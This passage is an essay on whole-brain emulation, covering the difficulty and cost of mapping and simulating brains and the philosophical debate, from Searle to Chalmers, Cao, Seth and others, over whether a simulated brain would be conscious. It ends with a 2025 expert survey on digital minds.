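The largest simulations have far more neurons but much weaker evidence of accuracy. The human-scale run by Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons with an average of about 560 synapses each. Common estimates for a real human brain are at least 1,100 per neuron. The run supports the assumption that people can build computers large enough to run crude models of the whole brain, but it provides almost no evidence that the simulated neurons behave like those in a human brain.

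Neuron count is a poor measure of a model's fidelity because it reflects the computer's capacity more than the model's accuracy. With enough memory, a programmer could connect 86 billion copies of a toy neuron at random, matching the number in a human brain without reproducing any human behaviour. To measure fidelity, researchers have to compare a model's predictions with a real nervous system, preferably while interfering with both, as the worm and fly teams did. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still has no standard criteria for this.

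Earlier projects have struggled to simulate larger brains. Schons recounts that the Blue Brain Project began trying to simulate a rodent brain in 2005, and that the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals. According to Thwaites and colleagues, the European Commission awarded the Human Brain Project €1 billion explicitly to build an accurate mathematical model of the brain, but the project had to scale back this aim after widespread criticism from scientists. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon now plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

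That schedule looks very optimistic compared with estimates of the time needed to map a mouse's brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a Wellcome Trust report that put it at up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of images. The imaging would cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

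Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to roughly $100 in recent projects on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping it for a billion dollars would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. Cost is therefore a severe practical limit, but no law of physics prevents it from falling below $100 per neuron.

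A complete map would still leave out much of what a simulation needs. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but reveal little about which receptors and ion channels the cells contain. These molecules affect how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Newer methods that expand the tissue can label many of them, but most existing maps lack such labels.

Recording a living brain fills in some of the gaps. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, but the method is too slow to resolve every spike. No one has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. Recordings can also be ambiguous. If neuron B always fires just after neuron A, A may be exciting B, or a third neuron may be exciting both. Researchers can distinguish these cases by stimulating A and seeing whether B responds, as they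 did in the worm. Doing this for every neuron in a living person is far beyond any current method.

The starting state is also hard to obtain, because the brain's electrical activity has stopped by the time it is scanned. Technicians have to preserve the brain after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. The simulation may not need a record of the lost activity, however. People keep their memories through deep anaesthesia, when brain activity changes drastically, so a programmer could probably start the simulation with typical voltages and let it settle into a normal rhythm. The programmer could not use typical values for the synapses, because differences between synapses probably store much of what one person remembers and another does not.

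To simulate a typical human brain, researchers could combine data from many people. To emulate one particular person, they would have to work out how billions of individual neurons behaved from the neurons' preserved structure and molecules, with few or no recordings to check the results against. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function directly from structure an unsolved challenge. They recommend solving it first in worms, young zebrafish and flies, where researchers can collect the wiring, molecules and activity from the same animal.

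## Whether a simulated brain would think or feel, given that a simulated windmill grinds no flour

Even if neuroscientists solved all these problems and accurately simulated someone's brain, Searle would deny that the computer understood or felt anything. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) points out that nobody could run a car on a simulation of burning petrol or digest a pizza with a simulated stomach. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, Reichert quotes Searle's similar remark that nobody expects "the computational model of rainstorms in London will leave us all wet".

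The windmill simulation described earlier is another example. A real mill turning at the steady speed the simulation calculated would deliver about 19 kilowatts to its millstones and grind a good deal of flour. The computer produces only numbers, however precisely it calculates them.

Searle thinks simulating a brain would not produce a mind, just as simulating a windmill produces no flour, because brains cause mental states through particular biological processes. Some kinds of thirst, for example, occur when the molecule angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. A simulation could describe this accurately down to the last synapse without anything feeling thirsty. Searle allows that a machine made of other materials might think, but it would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's, just as an electric engine needs enough power if it is to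 move a car as fast as a petrol engine does. He thinks running the right program could not provide those powers, because a program can run on almost anything, even "old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills".

### Flour, sums and sentences

Searle's examples show that an accurate simulation does not automatically share the properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated curry likewise feeds nobody. But some properties do carry over, which is why digital money is real money. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulates the logic gates of a pocket calculator. If someone types in 2 + 2, the simulated calculator really adds the numbers and answers 4.

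Chandaria and colleagues explain why a simulation can add numbers but cannot grind flour. A simulation keeps the pattern of relationships between a system's parts and discards the material. Grinding flour depends on the material, whereas addition depends only on the pattern, which silicon and gears can both provide.

| What the original does | Does a simulation do it? | What would supply the rest |
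|---|---|---|
| A windmill grinds flour | No | Grain, millstones and a motor |
| A calculator adds numbers | Yes | Nothing |
| A mathematician writes a proof | Yes | Nothing |
| A speaker produces sentences | Yes, as text | A loudspeaker, for the sound |
| A brain moves an arm | No, but it calculates the nerve signals | A robot arm |
| A brain feels pain | Disputed | Disputed |

Simulated speech, like simulated addition, is mostly the real thing. A sentence is a pattern of words, so a simulated speaker prints real sentences, which a reader can learn from or take offence at. Thought is harder to classify. Problem solving carries over to a simulation, because anyone can check a simulated mathematician's proof, but Searle denies that understanding does. He writes that simulation differs from duplication even for "thinking about arithmetic", and a pocket calculator gives the right sums without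 knowing what a number is.

Experience is the most difficult case because nobody knows whether pain depends on the pattern of activity in a brain or on the material it is made of. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's comparison with storms assumes an answer without giving a reason for it. Reichert makes the same criticism, and adds that someone who takes it for granted that a simulated brain would be conscious is also assuming the conclusion.

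### Adding a motor or a body

An engineer could use the simulated windmill to grind real flour by connecting the computer to a motor that turned real millstones at the calculated speed. The computer would control the speed, but the motor would have to draw about 19 kilowatts from the electricity supply, because simulated wind provides no power.

A brain controls its body mainly by sending signals, while the muscles supply nearly all the energy for lifting a cup. If a brain simulation were accurate and fast enough, a robot connected to it could catch a ball, hold a conversation and complain of a headache.

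So the windmill comparison doesn't rule out reproducing a brain's behaviour in a robot, but it doesn't follow that the robot would have the headache. Searle rejects the suggestion that cameras and robot arms would give a computer's symbols a meaning. In his example, a person answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Even if some of the symbols came from a camera and others controlled an arm, the person would still be matching shapes without knowing what they meant.

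Experience probably does not require outputs either, since people have vivid dreams while lying almost still. But some philosophers think experience depends partly on what a system can do in the world, so on their view a robot body might affect whether the simulation was conscious.

### Causal organisation

Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, argues that a simulated brain would have a mind. He calls the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another its "causal topology", and calls a property an "organisational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. He argues that having a mind is an organisational invariant, but most properties are not. An aeroplane can keep its causal topology while sitting on the ground, where it is not flying. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with metal ones that affected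 one another in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Grinding flour is not an organisational invariant either, because a system could have the same causal topology as a windmill without grinding any flour.

Chalmers thinks a simulated brain would have most mental properties. Belief, learning and perception are defined largely by their causes and effects. Knowledge is an exception, because it depends on the surroundings as well as the brain. A simulated person in a virtual town might believe that it was raining outside the computer, but could not know it if the weather there was dry.

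Searle's main argument is that programs consist only of rules for manipulating symbols, and that manipulating symbols isn't enough to produce the meaningful contents that minds have. Chalmers replies that this confuses a program with a computer running it. A program is an abstract set of rules, but in a running computer "circuits and voltages push each other around", much as neurons do.

Searle anticipated this kind of reply. He argues that if the physics of the machine matters, then the program alone doesn't produce the mind, and his opponents have given up their claim that the machine's physical features are irrelevant. This would be a good answer to someone who thought that a computer's heat or hum made it conscious. It is less effective against Chalmers, who relies only on a pattern of causes that every machine running the program must have, whatever the machine is made of.

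### Replacing neurons one at a time

Even if belief depends only on causal organisation, experience might not. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tries to show that experience does depend only on causal organisation. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He imagines replacing one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Tiny devices at the chip's edges convert the chemical and electrical signals. He then replaces a neighbouring neuron with a second chip, which can communicate directly with the first, and continues until the whole brain is silicon.

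Suppose the all-silicon brain has no experience. Then experience must have disappeared as chips replaced the neurons. If it disappeared all at once, swapping a single neuron for a chip would switch a whole field of vision on or off, which would be unlike any known law of nature. If it faded gradually, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experiences would not fade.

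Searle described what a patient might experience as chips replace their neurons. The patient is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be thinking "I can't see", because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle would not want to attribute the thought to the chips.

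A second version of the argument concerns the kind of experience. Suppose that a silicon brain would see blue where the original sees red. If surgeons replaced the 86 billion neurons in ten batches of 8.6 billion, at least one batch must make a noticeable difference to the colour. They could install a silicon copy of that batch beside the original neurons, with a switch to choose between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue and back again. But the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way, so the person would never notice, even while paying full attention.

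Chalmers adds that the molecules in a brain change constantly while the neurons continue to function in the same way. If experience depended on such details, the colours we experience might be switching all the time without our noticing.

Chalmers does not consider any of this a proof, and accepts that an opponent could insist that people like Joe are possible. Both versions rely on the premise that a rational, attentive person could not be badly wrong about their own experience. That is a reasonable generalisation from ordinary life. When people fall asleep, for example, their abilities fade along with their experience. But in all the familiar cases, what the brain does changes too. Nobody has observed a case in which only the material changed, and the premise is least secure there, where his argument needs it.

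An ordinary computer, unlike a brain full of chips, has no separate part for each neuron, so the argument needs another step. Chalmers imagines tiny demons in place of the chips. One demon takes over its neighbour's work and keeps a written record of both neurons' states, then takes over another's, until a single demon does everything. This is roughly what a processor does with its memory. He thinks the experience would survive and belong to the whole system, and that the demon would not share it, just as it would not share the experiences of an ant that crawled into its skull.

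In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) rejects this last step, holding that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. If so, the demon's records would describe the causes in a brain without being causes of the same kind. Harnad concedes that even if feeling depends on physical processes beyond computation, how and why we feel would remain a hard and perhaps insoluble problem.

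### Whether anything but a neuron could do a neuron's job

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that what a neuron does severely limits what could replace it. In 1967 Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with very different bodies could share the same mental states. This seemed more plausible when people thought of neurons mainly as switches. Neuroscientists have since learned that many activities besides all-or-nothing electrical signals play crucial roles.

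Besides producing the right electrical output, a replacement chip would therefore have to release and absorb neurotransmitters, respond to nitric oxide drifting through the tissue, exchange chemicals with glia, and grow new connections while removing old ones. It would also have to fit into the same space without overheating its neighbours. A device that could do all this might have to be much like a living cell.

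Chalmers's principle is that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this could be true even if no system without neurons and glia is conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation. The principle would then never apply to a computer.

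Chalmers allows that glia may be part of the organisation, in which case the surgeons would have to replace them too. He doubts that technical obstacles, such as a lack of space for the chips, matter much to a question of principle. Cao's objection is most serious midway through the process, when chips have to supply real chemicals to the remaining neurons, whereas two neighbouring chips could exchange numbers instead.

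Cao's objection weakens the replacement argument, though not the claim that a computer can simulate a brain. If nobody could physically build Joe, we have less reason to trust our intuitions about what he would experience.

### Why an ordinary computer might lack the right structure

According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, experience depends on how strongly a system's physical parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The theory applies to the machine, not to the program it runs.

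When two neurons in a brain excite each other, each cell acts directly on the other. Two chips wired together could do the same. An ordinary computer simulating them stores the two voltages as numbers in memory. Its processor reads one number, does some arithmetic and changes the other, then uses the same circuits for the next pair of neurons. The program's equations connect the two neurons in both directions, but the physical circuits have a quite different pattern of connections, which would be much the same if the computer were simulating a windmill.

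Supporters of the theory conclude that an ordinary computer would have almost no experience even while running a perfect simulation of a conscious brain. But they allow that a machine with a separate physical part for each neuron, connected as the neurons are, might be conscious.

This gives a clear reason to treat experience more like flour than like a sum, but it also commits supporters of the theory to a version of Joe. As one processor took over the work of more and more chips, the person's experience would dwindle while they went on describing bright colours. A supporter can accept this, since on the theory a system's experience need not match what it says. Someone who finds Joe incredible will take this as a reason to doubt the theory. A critic can also reply that the two simulated neurons do affect each other inside the computer, although the influence passes through a processor.

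### Life as a condition for experience

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that "consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms" (quoted by Reichert). In Seth's view, a brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive, and feelings such as hunger and pain are part of how it does so. This regulation extends down to the metabolism of individual cells. A simulation can represent a cell's energy supply as a number, but the computer keeps running when that number reaches zero.

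Seth also compares simulated brains with simulated storms, but Reichert reads this as a reminder that simulations do not inherit every property of what they simulate, rather than as a proof. Seth also co-wrote Chandaria's report, which describes Searle's version of the comparison as inconclusive.

Reichert replies to views like Seth's by asking what counts as living, which aspects of life matter for experience, and why. These questions are fair. Every being we confidently call conscious is alive, has a nervous system, and shares an evolutionary history with the others, so we can't conclude from this pattern alone that life is the cause. And if self-maintenance is what matters, engineers might one day build a machine that has to maintain itself. Seth's view is therefore a stronger objection to consciousness in ordinary computers than to consciousness in machines generally.

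### Computation as a description

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" rather than a physical process. Voltages in a circuit vary continuously, so someone has to decide which count as 0 and which as 1, and Lerchner holds that only a being that already has experiences can do so. If computation depends on an experiencing mind in this way, it cannot produce experience in the first place. Lerchner does not claim that only living things can be conscious, but argues that if an artificial system were conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution, not its program.

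This resembles Searle's complaint that a physical event is a symbol only if someone treats it as one. Chalmers has a reply to both, because he defines computation by causes, without reference to interpreters. Switches in a row, for example, still affect one another when nobody is there to read them.

Lerchner can respond that people still choose which physical differences to group as one state. They do, but the same is true of many descriptions of brains. A neuroscientist chooses to count every spike of roughly the right size as "a spike", and that choice does not change the neuron's effects on its neighbours. The harder question for Chalmers is whether experience depends on causes at this level of description or on finer physical details. Showing that people invented the labels 0 and 1 does not answer that question.

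Reichert also notes that the same equations can describe a swinging pendulum and a weight on a spring, so nothing in a computer determines which of the two it is "really" simulating. This ambiguity is a problem for the view that a computer becomes conscious because people interpret its numbers as a brain, but not for functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do. Functionalists believe only that the brain and the computer might share the organisation that matters, whether or not anyone interprets one as a simulation of the other.

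### Moods and motives in an emulation

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, bases doubts about brain emulation on the limits of a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, excited or prone to hallucinations, probably without changing any of these connections. Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation must choose between two positions. One is functionalism about something smaller than neurons, such as the brain's chemistry, which would require much greater resources to emulate. The other is the "biological theory" of consciousness, on which experience requires the specific hardware of a brain, so an emulation would have none.

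The philosopher Ned Block supports the biological theory with an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. If a cue then tells them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but could report only a few. If he is right, some functionalists are wrong to equate experience with having information available for reasoning and speech.

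This does not show that experience needs biological material. If people consciously see all twelve letters, some activity in their visual system presumably accounts for it, and a detailed simulation would reproduce that activity too. Mandelbaum does not endorse the biological theory either, calling it "extremely underspecified" but still very much in contention.

Mandelbaum also argues that an emulation without experience might be useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires. Without desires it might have no beliefs either, because a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Such emulations would be "giant calculators" that did nothing on their own.

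This worry is plausible for an emulation that leaves out the chemistry of motivation, but much less so for an accurate one. When a hungry person walks to the kitchen, neurons send signals to the leg muscles, and an accurate simulation would calculate the same signals. An emulation that sat idle would be inaccurate. Mandelbaum could still deny that the emulation really wanted food, but not that it would go and get some, unless feelings affect neurons in a way that the simulated physics leaves out.

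### What researchers could check

Researchers could compare an emulation's activity and behaviour with a real brain's, much as the worm and fly teams did with their models. They could also give the real brain an anaesthetic, simulate the same drug in the emulation, and check whether both stopped responding. But Searle and Chalmers could agree in advance on all these results, because they disagree only about whether the simulation would feel anything, which no instrument measures.

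The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that people could test whether a material can support experience by having surgeons replace their neurons with it bit by bit, and checking whether any experience disappeared. But if the replacements worked perfectly, they would send the usual signals to the muscles used for speech, so the patient would say that everything seemed normal whether or not it was. Other people would therefore learn nothing from the answer.

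Nobody can directly observe another person's experience either. Chalmers notes that one cannot disprove that only one conscious being exists. We infer that other people feel pain because they have bodies like ours and behave as we do when we are in pain. An emulation would match a person's behaviour and internal activity but not their material. How much this difference weakens the inference depends on whether the material matters to experience, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

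Chandaria and colleagues call this a calibration problem. Researchers can check signs of consciousness in humans against what people report, and extend them to animals that share much of our biology. But they have no confirmed case of a conscious machine to check against. Large language models are harder still to assess because they learned to produce human-like text from human writing. If one says it is in pain, an obvious alternative explanation is that it is imitating that writing.

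A brain emulation's complaint of pain would be better evidence in this respect. It would come from simulated neurons going through the same steps as the neurons of a person who complains of pain, not from training to sound human. This advantage would shrink if the programmers had filled gaps in their data by adjusting the model until it behaved like a person.

Researchers still need a theory of consciousness to decide how much weight to give any of this evidence. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the probability that a system is conscious, based on evidence about the system and the user's confidence in different theories. For current language models, the estimates ranged from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on how the user interpreted the evidence and which theories they favoured. Chandaria and colleagues present this range to show how much the assumptions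 matter, not as a measurement.

### What experts thought in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They defined a "digital mind" as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, a category that includes brain simulations as well as AI. The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%. Respondents gave a 73% chance that someone would eventually create one, and a median 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. They considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be AI based on machine learning.

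The sample was not representative of experts on consciousness, and Caviola and Saad warn that it probably over-represented people who consider digital minds plausible or important. They recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare. People who think conscious computers are impossible have little reason to join a digital minds research group. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

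The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that many people who study the subject take the possibility seriously, but poor evidence of what neuroscientists or philosophers in general believe. In a larger survey of AI researchers, which Caviola also worked on, the median respondent gave even odds that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050. The smaller survey had the same median, so the way its respondents were selected may not have distorted the timing forecasts much. Neither group had a way to detect experience in a computer, and both based their estimates on the same disputed arguments about what experience depends on.
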